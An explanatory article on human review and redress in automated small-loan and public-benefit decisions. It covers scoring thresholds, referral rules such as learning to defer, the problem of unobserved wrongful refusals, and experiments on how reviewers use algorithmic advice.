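# Human Review and Redress in Automated Small Loans and Public Services

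## How automated loan and benefit decisions work, and where people enter

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or in effect makes because staff follow its output without weighing it. Lenders use automated decisions to approve or refuse loans of a few dollars over the phone, and public agencies use them to award grants, stop payments and choose people to investigate. The software often uses a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay, to be eligible or to have received money in error. The threshold is the score at which the outcome changes, for example from refusal to approval. A human in the loop is an arrangement in which a person takes part in a decision that software helps to make. *Humans in the Loop*, by the American legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), uses the phrase for the person, "an individual involved in a single, particular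 algorithmic decision".

### One phone loan

Phone loans spread in Kenya after 2012, when the telecoms company Safaricom and a commercial bank launched M-Shwari, which lends through customers' mobile-money accounts. About 32% of Kenyan adults now borrow from mobile-money providers, according to a 2025 World Bank count quoted in *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026). *Responsible Digital Credit* (Izaguirre, Arenaza and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the financial-inclusion group CGAP, reports that approval often takes seconds and involves no human review. A first loan can be as small as $0.50.

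*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps at one Nigerian lender. The customer installs an app and needs a bank account, but no credit history. The lender's software turns data on how the customer uses the phone into a score and compares it with a threshold. Signs of fraud can lead to rejection whatever the score. Successful applicants choose from three offers on the screen, and the loan is typically due after 28 days, at 15% to 22% interest a month. Customers who repay gradually qualify for larger loans, while those who default cannot borrow from that lender again.

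Kenya's main mobile-money service, M-Pesa, sends a text message after every transaction, so an app with permission to read texts can rebuild much of a customer's account statement. Mwesigwa spent nine months among Nairobi's credit-scoring firms and found that many considered these messages the best source available. The firms combine them with records from credit bureaus, which collect repayment histories.

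Scoring may follow fixed rules that people write in advance or a model that software derives from past cases. A new lender has no past loans to learn from, so experienced staff award points for traits they expect to go with repayment. One data scientist told Mwesigwa and colleagues that this was "guesswork, but expert guesswork". One startup assumed that people with a lot of money passing through their accounts would repay a tiny loan, but a staff member recalled that only about 20% did. These customers were borrowing from five or six lenders at once and did not mind the small penalties. Once a lender has enough results, software can search them for patterns that separate borrowers who repaid from those who did not. Lenders also apply rules on top of scores. One Kenyan bank, for example, lends 1,000 shillings to a customer who can afford 1,500.

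Somebody has to choose the threshold, however the score is produced. A lower threshold lets in more people, and more of them default. *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Loan Repayment* (2017), an early test of learned scores, plots the default rate against the share of borrowers that a lender accepts. Some firms give riskier customers a smaller limit instead of refusing them.

### One monthly grant

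South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant follows a similar sequence but uses a simple rule instead of a score. The government introduced it in May 2020 for working-age adults who could not support themselves. About nine million people are approved for the grant, which pays R370 a month. Fourteen basic foods cost R414.86 in June 2026, according to Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026).

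*A peak behind South Africa’s digitalised grants system*, by the investigative group Open Secrets in Daily Maverick (2026), describes how grant applications are checked. An applicant enters a name, address, phone number, identity details and choice of bank account online. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) compares these with government records of salaries, unemployment insurance, student aid, tax and other grants. SASSA explains that the applicant sees the status "pending" until the checks finish. The agency also sends a file to the banks, where a program adds up all the money that came into the account in the previous month and reports whether the total exceeds R624. This check runs every month, and the applicant gets nothing for any month in which the total is over the limit. Under regulations from 2022, the bank's result prevails when it conflicts with the government's records,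 as Judge Leonard Twala (2025) recounts in the Pretoria High Court's judgment on the grant.

The bank check was meant to fix problems with older data. Tax records could lag by 18 months, and an agency manager admitted that the old databases had shut out many people who should have qualified. But a deposit total doesn't show what the money was for. Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother in KwaZulu-Natal, received the grant until January 2023, when the agency stopped it because of "additional income". That income was R1,000 towards her own mother's burial. The check had correctly detected the deposit, and the rule treated it as means of support.

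A fixed rule can remove many people's approval at once. When the agency added the bank check to its monthly run, about 1.9 million existing recipients lost their approval in a single August, according to the South African Government's *SASSA Plan Reduces SRD Grant Rejection Rates*. The agency then agreed to reconsider the check. Approval also does not guarantee payment. Campaigners say that 10% to 15% of approved people go unpaid each month, as reported in SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026).

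### Two kinds of error, and who pays for them

Wrongful refusal means turning down someone who would have repaid a loan or was entitled to a benefit, and wrongful approval means accepting someone who then defaults or was not entitled.

In lending, a wrongful approval hurts the lender first. Björkegren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the average M-Shwari loan was about $4.80, at 7.5% a month. A loan of that size earns 36 cents in interest, so the lender needs more than thirteen repaid loans to make up for one that is lost entirely. A Kenyan bank manager told Mwesigwa and colleagues to expect 20% to 30% of new mass-market borrowers to default, with the good customers paying for the bad. The borrower suffers as well. By 2020 Kenya's credit bureaus held negative listings on more than 2.6 million people, about 15% of whom owed less than $2.

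A lender that wrongly refuses an applicant loses a good customer and never finds out, because the applicant has no chance to repay, and the applicant bears the other harms. The Nigerian lender's experiment showed some of these effects. It approved a random half of 46,937 applicants regardless of score, unless their applications raised fraud flags. Researchers interviewed 1,618 people from the two halves about three months later. Automatic approval had raised subjective well-being by 0.281 standard deviations, mostly by reducing depression, with no large effect on income or spending. Being refused a $15 loan therefore seems to matter more than one would expect from the amount, at least in the short run. The estimate includes people who later defaulted, so it measures the value of access to credit in general and is only indirect evidence of the harm of a wrongful refusal.

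A lender loses profit when it turns away too many good customers, but a government saves public money when it wrongly refuses a benefit and spends it when it wrongly approves one. Pressure to correct wrongful refusals therefore has to come from complaints, courts or voters. Twala found that the social development department and the agency had stayed within budget by using procedural barriers to keep qualifying people out. The government says its checks are due diligence against paying people in error. Its appeal suspended the judgment, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the applicants at that hearing put wrongful exclusion by the databases at 33%. Two lawyers involved in the case wrote in Daily Maverick that people who are refused can go to bed hungry or have no money for water and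 electricity (*Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*, 2026).

### Four points at which a person can enter

People are involved throughout a phone loan. An agent may help a customer install the app or check an identity card, and a collector may call when payment is late. A reviewer is a person with the power to change what the software decided or recommended, so neither the agent nor the collector is one. An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the software's output. Reviewers can enter the process at four points.

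A person may review every case before the decision takes effect. Kenya's savings and credit cooperatives still do something similar, as borrowers with bad credit bureau records can get loans through directors and loan officers who know them. An engineer whom Mwesigwa interviewed blamed this practice for many of the country's bad loans.

When people review cases on referral, the software decides most cases itself and passes the rest to a reviewer, so it also controls what the reviewer sees. In *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, Clyde (2021) makes this point about social-media moderation, where software picks out suspect posts and then picks which of those reach a person. Likewise, a lender's reviewers would never see an application from a good customer whom the software had refused with confidence.

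Staff or outside auditors sometimes reopen a sample of finished cases to look for patterns. This comes late for the people concerned, but it can expose a fault that would look like bad luck in any single case. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MiDAS that accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began taking their wages and tax refunds when they didn't answer. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit later found 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those involving a human reviewer. The gap suggests that reviewers helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still a high error rate.

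In some systems, a person reviews the decision only if the applicant objects. This is the cheapest arrangement, but it misses everyone who does not know there was a decision to contest, or who gives up.

### What the person is there to do

People can serve different purposes even when they enter the process at the same point. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles, which are easier to remember when grouped by whom or what they serve.

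| Serves | Role | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| The quality of the decision | Corrective | Catches errors and bias, and adapts a general rule to an unusual case |
| | Resilience | Takes over, or stops the system, when it fails |
| | Friction | Slows down a process that runs too fast |
| The person affected | Justificatory | Gives reasons |
| | Dignitary | Treats the applicant as a person instead of a data record |
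| | Interface | Helps the applicant deal with the system |
| The organisation or its staff | Accountability | Answers for the outcome, or takes the blame for it |
| | Stand-in | Shows that somebody has done something about automation |
| | "Warm body" | Keeps a job |

One person can fill several of these roles, and most of them require no power over the result. The South African government's lawyer told the appeal court that free call centres provide human intervention and that staff at self-help kiosks assist applicants (SABC News, *SASSA tells court measures are in place to improve SRD grant access*, 2026). This interface work may help someone struggling with an online form, but it does not help someone whose funeral money was counted as income unless the person on the phone can reverse the refusal.

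Crootof and colleagues consider it fair to hold responsible a reviewer who has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. They call a reviewer without these a "liability sponge", a phrase from Elish and Hwang, because that person absorbs the blame for a result that someone else designed.

### Nominal review and silent automation

In nominal review, a person signs off on a result but lacks the time, information or authority to change it. Courts and regulators have their own tests of human involvement, which a later section covers. The South African agency's manager said that "in the beginning" the call centre sent complaints about the bank check to the agency's IT department, which forwarded them to an IT worker at the bank to check whether the program had made a mistake. At least three people might handle a complaint, but they were asked whether the sum was right,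 which it was in Sibya's case. The appeal rules also barred new evidence, so an appellant could not add proof of what a deposit was for.

The wider problem is silent automation. An automated decision is silent if nobody tells the person about it, nobody is accountable for it, or nobody can get it changed.

The World Bank counts consumers who are "unaware or powerless" among the risks of algorithmic credit scoring, and recommends a right to request human intervention. Kenyan phone companies, for example, reissue dormant numbers, and a number's new owner can inherit a stranger's record of default without any reason to suspect it. It is hard to tell who is responsible when several firms deliver one loan. Izaguirre and colleagues note that a shopper who pays in instalments may think the shop is lending the money when a separate company is, and may not know where to complain. As an example of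 decisions that nobody can change, Crootof and colleagues describe a clerk at a motor vehicle office who can only reply "that's all the computer will let me do".

A system can lose meaningful human review gradually, without anyone deciding to remove it. Suppose ten reviewers share 200 cases a day. In an eight-hour day, each case gets 24 minutes. If half the reviewers leave and the caseload doubles, each case gets six minutes. If the caseload then quadruples, each gets ninety seconds. The written procedure still promises human review, but the reviewers are probably accepting whatever the software recommends, which makes the decisions automated. In an opinion piece, Clyde predicts that companies will drift this way because the point of automating is to save labour. This is a forecast, not a measurement, but the mechanism is plausible. "Skill fade", the loss of ability in people who mostly watch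 a machine work, would make the drift harder to reverse.

Loans of a few dollars leave little money for human review. The average M-Shwari loan earns 36 cents of interest, which also has to cover defaults and the cost of funds. A few minutes of a reviewer's time could use up all of it. A lender can more easily afford to have someone review a sample of refusals, because one bad rule affects many applicants. One Nairobi startup, for instance, treats several people borrowing from the same phone as a warning sign, although sharing a phone is common in rural and low-income households.

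## Deciding which cases a person should see

Lenders and agencies that cannot afford to have a person review every case need a rule for choosing which ones to refer. The obvious rule is to refer the cases the software is unsure about. Researchers have worked out when that rule is right and have since found a better one, but both depend on information that small-loan lenders seldom have.

### Chow's rule

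Chow proposed an early answer in 1970. Charge one point for every wrong decision and a smaller amount, c, for every case that goes to somebody else. Let p be the probability that an applicant will repay. Approving is wrong with probability 1 − p and refusing is wrong with probability p, so passing the case on is cheapest when both of these exceed c:

- approve if p is above 1 − c
- refuse if p is below c
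- refer if p lies between c and 1 − c

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a referral cost of c = 0.2, where the software approves when p is above 0.8, refuses when p is below 0.2 and refers the rest to a person. Values of 0.88 and 0.96 therefore both lead to approval. The referral band narrows as c rises and disappears at c = 0.5, because guessing at random is wrong only half the time. The traffic-light referral at German banks, covered in a later section, also sends the middle cases to a person.

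This form of the rule assumes that both errors are equally bad and that review has a fixed cost. Neither assumption suits small loans. A default costs the lender several times the interest, and reviewers make more mistakes on some kinds of case than on others.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer replaces the fixed cost with an estimate of how well the reviewer would do on each case. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) introduced the idea, and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved what the best rule is. Write x for everything the software knows about a case. The software should defer, meaning hand over the decision, if

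P(reviewer is right, given x) ≥ P(software's best answer is right, given x)

If asking the reviewer has its own cost, the left side must exceed the right by at least that cost. Chow's rule is the special case in which handing over a case costs the same for every applicant.

The two rules can give opposite answers. Suppose the software is 75% sure about one applicant, and reviewers get cases like that right 70% of the time. It is 90% sure about a second applicant, and reviewers get cases like that right 97% of the time. Chow's rule with c = 0.2 refers the first applicant to a reviewer and leaves the second to the software. If reviews are free, learning to defer does the reverse.

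To train such a model, Mozannar and Sontag use past cases for which they know both the correct answer and the expert's answer. They add "defer" to the list of possible outputs. The model spreads a total weight of 1 over the outputs, and training reduces

−log(weight on the correct answer) − e × log(weight on "defer")

where e is 1 if the expert was right about that case and 0 if not. Putting weight on "defer" therefore pays off only for the kinds of case that the expert tends to get right.

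Training the software by itself and then comparing its confidence with the expert's is simpler, but it can fail. Mozannar and Sontag show this with an invented population of two groups and a model that can only draw straight lines. The expert is always right about the larger group, which no straight line can sort. A model trained on everyone draws a line that suits neither group, while one trained together with the referral rule leaves the larger group to the expert and draws a good line for the smaller one.

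*Predict Responsibly* found that learning to defer was more accurate than plain rejection at every referral rate, and that the best versions beat both the software and the decision-maker working alone. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on photographs, offensive posts and chest X-rays, partly with simulated experts. These results support the method in general but provide little evidence about loan officers.

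The formula also treats the reviewer's accuracy as fixed, but referral may change it. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) points out that when one outcome is rare, these systems tend to refer a disproportionate share of the rare cases. The reviewer then sees many similar cases in a row and may judge them differently than in a normal mix. A reviewer's skill can also change over time, a problem *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses.

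Handing over the whole decision can also waste information. In a constructed task in *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025), the right answer depends on two facts, but the software has only one and the expert has only the other. Even always picking the better of their two answers falls short, because neither answer uses both facts. Lending is often similar. The software has data on an applicant's cash flow, while a loan officer may have soft information, meaning facts that are hard to put into data fields, such as why a payment was late. A reviewer who sees the software's data and adds to it should do better than one who starts without it.

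### Working out the value of a review

A worked example with invented numbers shows which cases a lender would want to refer. A $50 loan earns $7.50 if the customer repays and loses the whole $50 if not. Approving an applicant with repayment probability p is worth

7.50p − 50(1 − p) = 57.5p − 50

which is positive when p is above about 0.87. Refusing is worth nothing to the lender.

Now add a reviewer who costs $1 per case, approves 70% of the applicants who would repay and approves 20% of those who would not. A review is worth

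0.7 × 7.50p − 0.2 × 50(1 − p) − 1 = 15.25p − 11

The lender's best policy is to refuse when p is below 0.72, refer the case for review when p is between 0.72 and 0.92, and approve when p is higher. At p = 0.85, the software alone would refuse, but a review is worth $1.96 more than refusing. At p = 0.50, a review loses $3.38, so the lender refuses without one.

These figures leave out the harm a refusal does to the applicant. Suppose each wrongful refusal does $15 of harm. At p = 0.50, half of the applicants reviewed would repay, and review reverses the refusal for 70% of them, or 35 in every hundred reviewed. That prevents $5.25 of harm per case. The lender loses $3.38 per case, so the net benefit to society is about $1.88.

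| Probability of repayment | Approve | Refuse, lender only | Review, lender only | Refuse, counting harm | Review, counting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −$21.25 | $0 | −$3.38 | −$7.50 | −$5.63 |
| 0.85 | −$1.13 | $0 | $1.96 | −$12.75 | −$1.86 |
| 0.95 | $4.63 | $0 | $3.49 | −$14.25 | −$0.79 |

Counting the harm lowers the band for review to between 0.43 and 0.83. A right to review would protect applicants between 0.43 and 0.72, whom the lender's own calculation leaves out. Above 0.83, approving people outright would be better than paying for a review. An agency that hands out grants has even less reason than a lender to pay for such reviews, since it saves money by refusing people.

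The answer depends heavily on the invented numbers. If every default also harmed the borrower by more than $18.75, the gain from review at 0.50 would vanish. A reviewer who approved 70% of good applicants and 70% of bad ones would lose $1.79 a case at 0.85. Loan size also matters, because with the same 15% interest and the same reviewer, a $1 review never pays for the lender on loans below about $15.

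The $15 of harm is also a guess. Two experiments provide evidence that the harm is not zero, but neither puts a dollar value on a refusal. In the Nigerian experiment, Björkegren and colleagues found that the gain in well-being came from applicants who scored below the threshold, with no measurable effect on those above it. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) reports an experiment at a South African lender that charged 200% a year. Six to twelve months later, marginal applicants who got a second chance at a loan were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to go hungry. They also reported more depression and stress, whereas depression fell in Nigeria.

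### When the software is confident and wrong

A referral band catches an error only if the software scores the case as uncertain. Suppose a woman shares a phone with several relatives who also borrow, and the software gives her a repayment probability of 0.30 when the true figure is 0.90. Her score is far below both bands in the example, so no reviewer sees her application, although approving it would earn the lender $1.75 on average.

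Chow's rule is optimal only if the probability estimates are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. Fumera and colleagues, cited in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), found that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off, and proposed separate limits for different classes of case. Separate limits help with errors that the designers know about, but not with mistakes that don't appear in anyone's data.

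This kind of mistake is hard to detect in lending data. A lender's model learns from customers the lender accepted, so it has to extrapolate to the applicants least like them. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) warn in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that the model can be overconfident about refused applicants, and that its predictions become less reliable the more those applicants differ from past customers.

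### Finding wrongful refusals

Refused applicants leave no repayment record. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls this a problem of "selective labels", in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Tests on approved applicants therefore mismeasure a model's accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, a test on past customers predicted that about 1.4% of the loans a model approved would go bad, but about 21% did when the model chose among new applicants. Missing outcomes also undermine learning to defer, because its formula depends on whether the reviewer was right, and when a reviewer refuses an applicant, there is no outcome to check.

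Lenders often guess how refused applicants would have behaved, which the industry calls reject inference. Kozodoi and colleagues tried several methods on data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Ignoring refused applicants produced a bad-loan rate of 23.9% among those the model would approve. Treating every refused applicant as a defaulter raised it to 31.4%, and the best method lowered it to 22.1%. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. It concludes, more pessimistically, that the data cannot determine the error that reject inference is meant to correct.

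The direct solution is to approve some applicants at random. Monedo did this for 1,967 applicants, and 66% of them fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of customers it had accepted normally. Monedo had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If the random sample and the normal customers came from the same pool, these figures imply that roughly 16% to 27% of the people it refused would have repaid. That is too few to justify lending to everyone it refused, but a reviewer who could identify the people who would repay would find many of them.

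Random approval costs money and puts some people into debts they cannot repay. In the $50 example, an approval at a probability of 0.80 loses $4 on average, and one at 0.50 loses $21.25. A lender can limit the cost by sampling more heavily near the threshold, as long as it records each applicant's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. It can also keep the sample small, as the Nigerian lender did by automatically approving only 4% of new applicants during its trial.

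Karlan and Zinman used a cheaper design that randomly gave some refused applicants a second chance. Loan officers at eight branches first sorted their refusals into 705 hopeless cases and 787 marginal ones. A computer then randomly chose half of the marginal applicants with better credit scores and a quarter of those with worse ones, and the officers were told to approve them. Of the 325 people chosen, 53% got a loan. The officers' pay gave them a reason to avoid risk, and the branch manager had the final say. There was some evidence that the extra loans were profitable, which suggests that the normal process had been too strict, though they were much less profitable than the lender's usual loans. The experiment could not show whether staff were wrong about the 705 applicants they considered hopeless, because none of them could be chosen.

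A lender can also look at how refused applicants handle other debts. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) follows the credit reports of US mortgage applicants, more than 90% of whom had another loan. Refused applicants defaulted more often on their other loans than accepted applicants did. Checking other debts costs very little, but it works badly for phone borrowers with no formal credit history, and repaying one loan does not prove that a person would have repaid another.

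Public agencies have an easier task because entitlement does not depend on what happens later. A reviewer can reopen a sample of refusals and check them against the rules. The United States does this for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poor households buy food. In fiscal year 2023, checks found at least one fault in 44.5% of cases in which a state had refused, ended or suspended benefits, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. Many of the faults were unclear notices or missed deadlines, and the decision itself was wrong in 17% of cases. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, overstates the problem by treating the entire 2024 rate, 43.81%, as wrongful refusals and terminations. It also points out that the rate misses some wrongful refusals, because the check counts a refusal as correct when the applicant could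 not get through to a caseworker for the required interview.

### A simulation of reviewed food benefits

States have a much stronger incentive to find wrong payments than wrong refusals. The payment error rate, which measures overpayments and underpayments as a share of all benefits issued, was 10.93% nationally in fiscal year 2024. According to the USDA, a 2025 law will require states with a rate of 6% or more to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of their benefit costs, in most cases from October 2027. Some states therefore have an experienced staff member check selected cases before the money goes out.

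*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, November 2026) simulates three ways of choosing which cases to check. The data came from audits in which state staff had re-examined files and interviewed households again, so the true errors were known. In risk-based review, a model trained on 2022 and 2023 cases ranks the 2024 cases by their chance of containing an error, and a reviewer searches the riskiest ones. In AI-based review, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that do not match a payslip. In combined review, a reviewer checks the flags first, in order of risk, and then searches the cases that have none.

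Chohlas-Wood created the flags from the known errors, without having a language model read any files, and assumed that AI would catch 80% of the errors that leave a trace in the documents and that 80% of its flags would be correct. Income from a job that the applicant never mentioned leaves no trace, so it never produced a flag. Checking a flag took five minutes and fixed 80% of the real errors reviewed. An ordinary check of one part of a case, such as earned income, took ten minutes and had a 50% chance of fixing the errors there.

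Twenty-seven jurisdictions started at or above 6%. Combined review brought 26 of them below it, compared with 25 for risk-based review and 19 for AI flags alone. In the 25 jurisdictions where both risk-based and combined review could do this, risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much as combined review. AI flags alone could quickly bring California below 6%, but not Massachusetts, where too many errors were of kinds that AI would miss. Review generally cost far less than even the smallest penalty.

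The finding that combined review is cheaper than risk-based review is fairly robust. It held in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time. The sevenfold saving is much less certain. It fell to 2.8-fold when ordinary checks fixed 80% of errors, and to 3.5-fold when those checks took five minutes. In practice, experienced staff in one state needed less than five minutes to check both earned and unearned income, which is faster than any speed in the simulation. Chohlas-Wood also never varied the assumption that 80% of flags are correct, although false flags waste reviewers' time and could lead to needless requests for documents.

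A simulation cannot show whether a language model would find 80% of the visible errors, or whether tired reviewers would check its flags properly. The next section covers how real reviewers behave. This simulation also cannot show any effect on wrongful refusals, because its data include only households that received benefits. Reviewers would correct some underpayments, which would help those households. But a state can also lower its payment error rate by turning away difficult cases. FRAC points out that a state that refused everybody would have an error rate of zero.

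## What experiments show about people who check algorithms

A reviewer improves on software only by changing its wrong outputs and leaving its correct ones alone. People can fail at either task. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when the other evidence shows it to be wrong, and algorithm aversion means rejecting its advice when following it would have been better.

The more accurate the software, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve the results. Suppose the software gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors but also overturns 5% of its correct decisions. The reviewer fixes 40 cases but gets 45 wrong that had been right, so the results get slightly worse. If the software had been right in only 700 cases, the same reviewer would fix 120 and get 35 wrong.

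### People and software together

Experiments show a similar pattern on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI, software that produces text or images. They measured performance in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scales. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. Only 171 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

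They left out simple predictive models, which many lenders use for credit scores. But their 2024 review, which covered mostly older kinds of AI, had similar results. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks down that 0.23 loss. The combination outperformed people by 0.46 where people were better than the software, but fell short of the software by 0.54 where the software was better. In a 2024 experiment, physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with the AI model GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

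Which comparison matters depends on how decisions are made now. An agency whose staff decide everything by hand can expect software to help them. A lender that adds reviewers to an already good score is in the situation where people and software together did worst. These findings are averages over very different tasks, though, and results varied widely. AI agents also searched for and read the papers for the 2026 review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

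### Early experiments with risk scores

Ben Green and Yiling Chen, then both at Harvard, ran some of the first experiments on how people use risk scores in lending. For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), they asked online workers to predict the risk posed by criminal defendants and loan applicants. Some participants also saw a score in one of several formats, and almost every format made their predictions more accurate. But participants could not judge their own accuracy or the software's in any format, and they did not rely on the score more when it performed better. They also responded to the score in racially biased ways.

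A more accurate prediction does not always produce a better decision. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,140 laypeople in the United States decided on either pretrial release or government loans for home improvements. The experiment separated estimating an applicant's risk from deciding how much risk to accept. Seeing an algorithm's risk score improved participants' estimates, but it also made those in the loan task more cautious at every level of perceived risk. They gave out 8.3% less aid, although nobody had told them to tighten the policy. If public servants reacted in the same way, an agency could become stricter just by showing them a risk score.

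### The European Commission's experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany for an experiment in the summer of 2023, half from banking and half from hiring (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). More than half of them often used decision-support software at work.

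The researchers first needed applicants whose later behaviour they knew. They had 528 members of the public play a game in which each person borrowed 100 tokens, worth €4.30, and the game tripled them. Borrowers could then return any of the 300 tokens to the lender, and returned 108 on average. For the hiring task, the same people added up numbers for five minutes.

The team then trained two kinds of model to predict who would do well. The "fair" one used age, education, income and an interview score based on a questionnaire. The "generic" one also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

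Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the participants, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic AI. Those with AI saw an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each characteristic. The researchers also told them which kind of AI they had, and warned the generic group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

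Participants relied equally on the fair and the generic AI, and not much on either. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher than the other's, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. Most would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time, and as a group they earned no more than the people without AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion and not automation bias.

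However, the reviewers did not prevent discrimination. Participants without AI tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the advantage for women but not for Germans. With the generic AI, participants discriminated against women and Italians. They had received a warning about it and ignored most of its advice, but its small remaining influence was enough to reverse the gender bias.

Before choosing, participants had said which kinds of applicant they preferred. These preferences also affected their choices, and did so equally in all three groups, so the software neither reduced personal bias nor made it worse. Gaudeul and colleagues cite earlier work, including Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's 2023 paper on public-sector decisions, which suggests that people follow advice selectively, when it supports what they already believe.

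The loans in this experiment had no interest, due date or penalty. Repayment depended on how generous the borrower felt, which is different from whether a family can afford an instalment. Participants may have had good reason to doubt that age and education could predict generosity. They also had no way to call an applicant or ask for a document, although they told interviewers afterwards that their strength was assessing a person's particular situation. The experiment is good evidence that a reviewer who sees only the same few facts as the software will not reliably catch its bias, but it provides much less evidence about a reviewer who can gather new information.

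### Checking court files

A more encouraging result comes from debt collection. When a person sued for a debt does not respond, a US court can grant a default judgment, which means the creditor wins uncontested and may lead to deductions from the person's wages. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases in the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so court staff are often the only people checking the creditor's claim. They review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgments a year and spend about four minutes on each.

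In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to companies that buy old debts. In 4% of them, a major defect should have prevented any judgment. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected before judgment.

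The researchers built an assistant that uses a language model to check each legal requirement. It searches the file for relevant passages, confirms that the quotations appear in the file, and then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" with links to the pages. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. A random half had the assistant.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took about 26% less time per requirement.

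| Requirement | Students alone | Software alone | Students with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment recent enough to sue | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
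| Amount requested matches the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Students and software together did at least slightly better than the software alone on six of the seven requirements, unlike the average in the pooled experiments. These differences are small and could be due to chance. The evidence that the combination did better than students working alone is much stronger.

Students adopted some of the software's errors. For each requirement, the researchers counted the cases the software got wrong and compared how students with and without the software had judged those cases. Students with the software caught most of its mistakes, but they accepted a few in cases that unassisted students judged correctly. They gained more from its correct advice than they lost by accepting those mistakes.

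Few of the test cases had serious defects, so the results are least certain for the errors that matter most. Students working alone spotted 8 of the 11 defects that should have prevented a judgment, and students with the assistant spotted 9. The improvement was larger for defects that should have reduced the amount, from about 11 of 18 to 17. When time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, which may have lowered the scores of the unassisted group, who worked more slowly.

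### Scores that barely moved experts

In at least one setting, automation bias was also less common among experts than one might fear. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 19,545 real applications to a selective US university. Deliberately showing admissions officers bad scores would have been unfair to applicants, so officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The two models were trained on slightly different past data.

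The models' scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, differed for 73% of applicants. For these people, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the true effect could be zero or as large as about one percentage point. The experiment rules out a large effect, but an increase of one percentage point would still matter to these applicants. The university admitted only about 4% of them, so it would improve a person's chances by roughly a quarter.

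The officers also had much more information than the score. They read essays and recommendation letters, and the university never used the score as a threshold. A reviewer at a phone lender may have little besides the data that went into the score. Admissions decisions have no agreed correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the officers were right to give the score so little weight. People who ignore arbitrary differences between scores may also ignore useful ones.

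### Green's case against required oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, others call for staff to use their discretion, and the most demanding require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that most research suggests they cannot.

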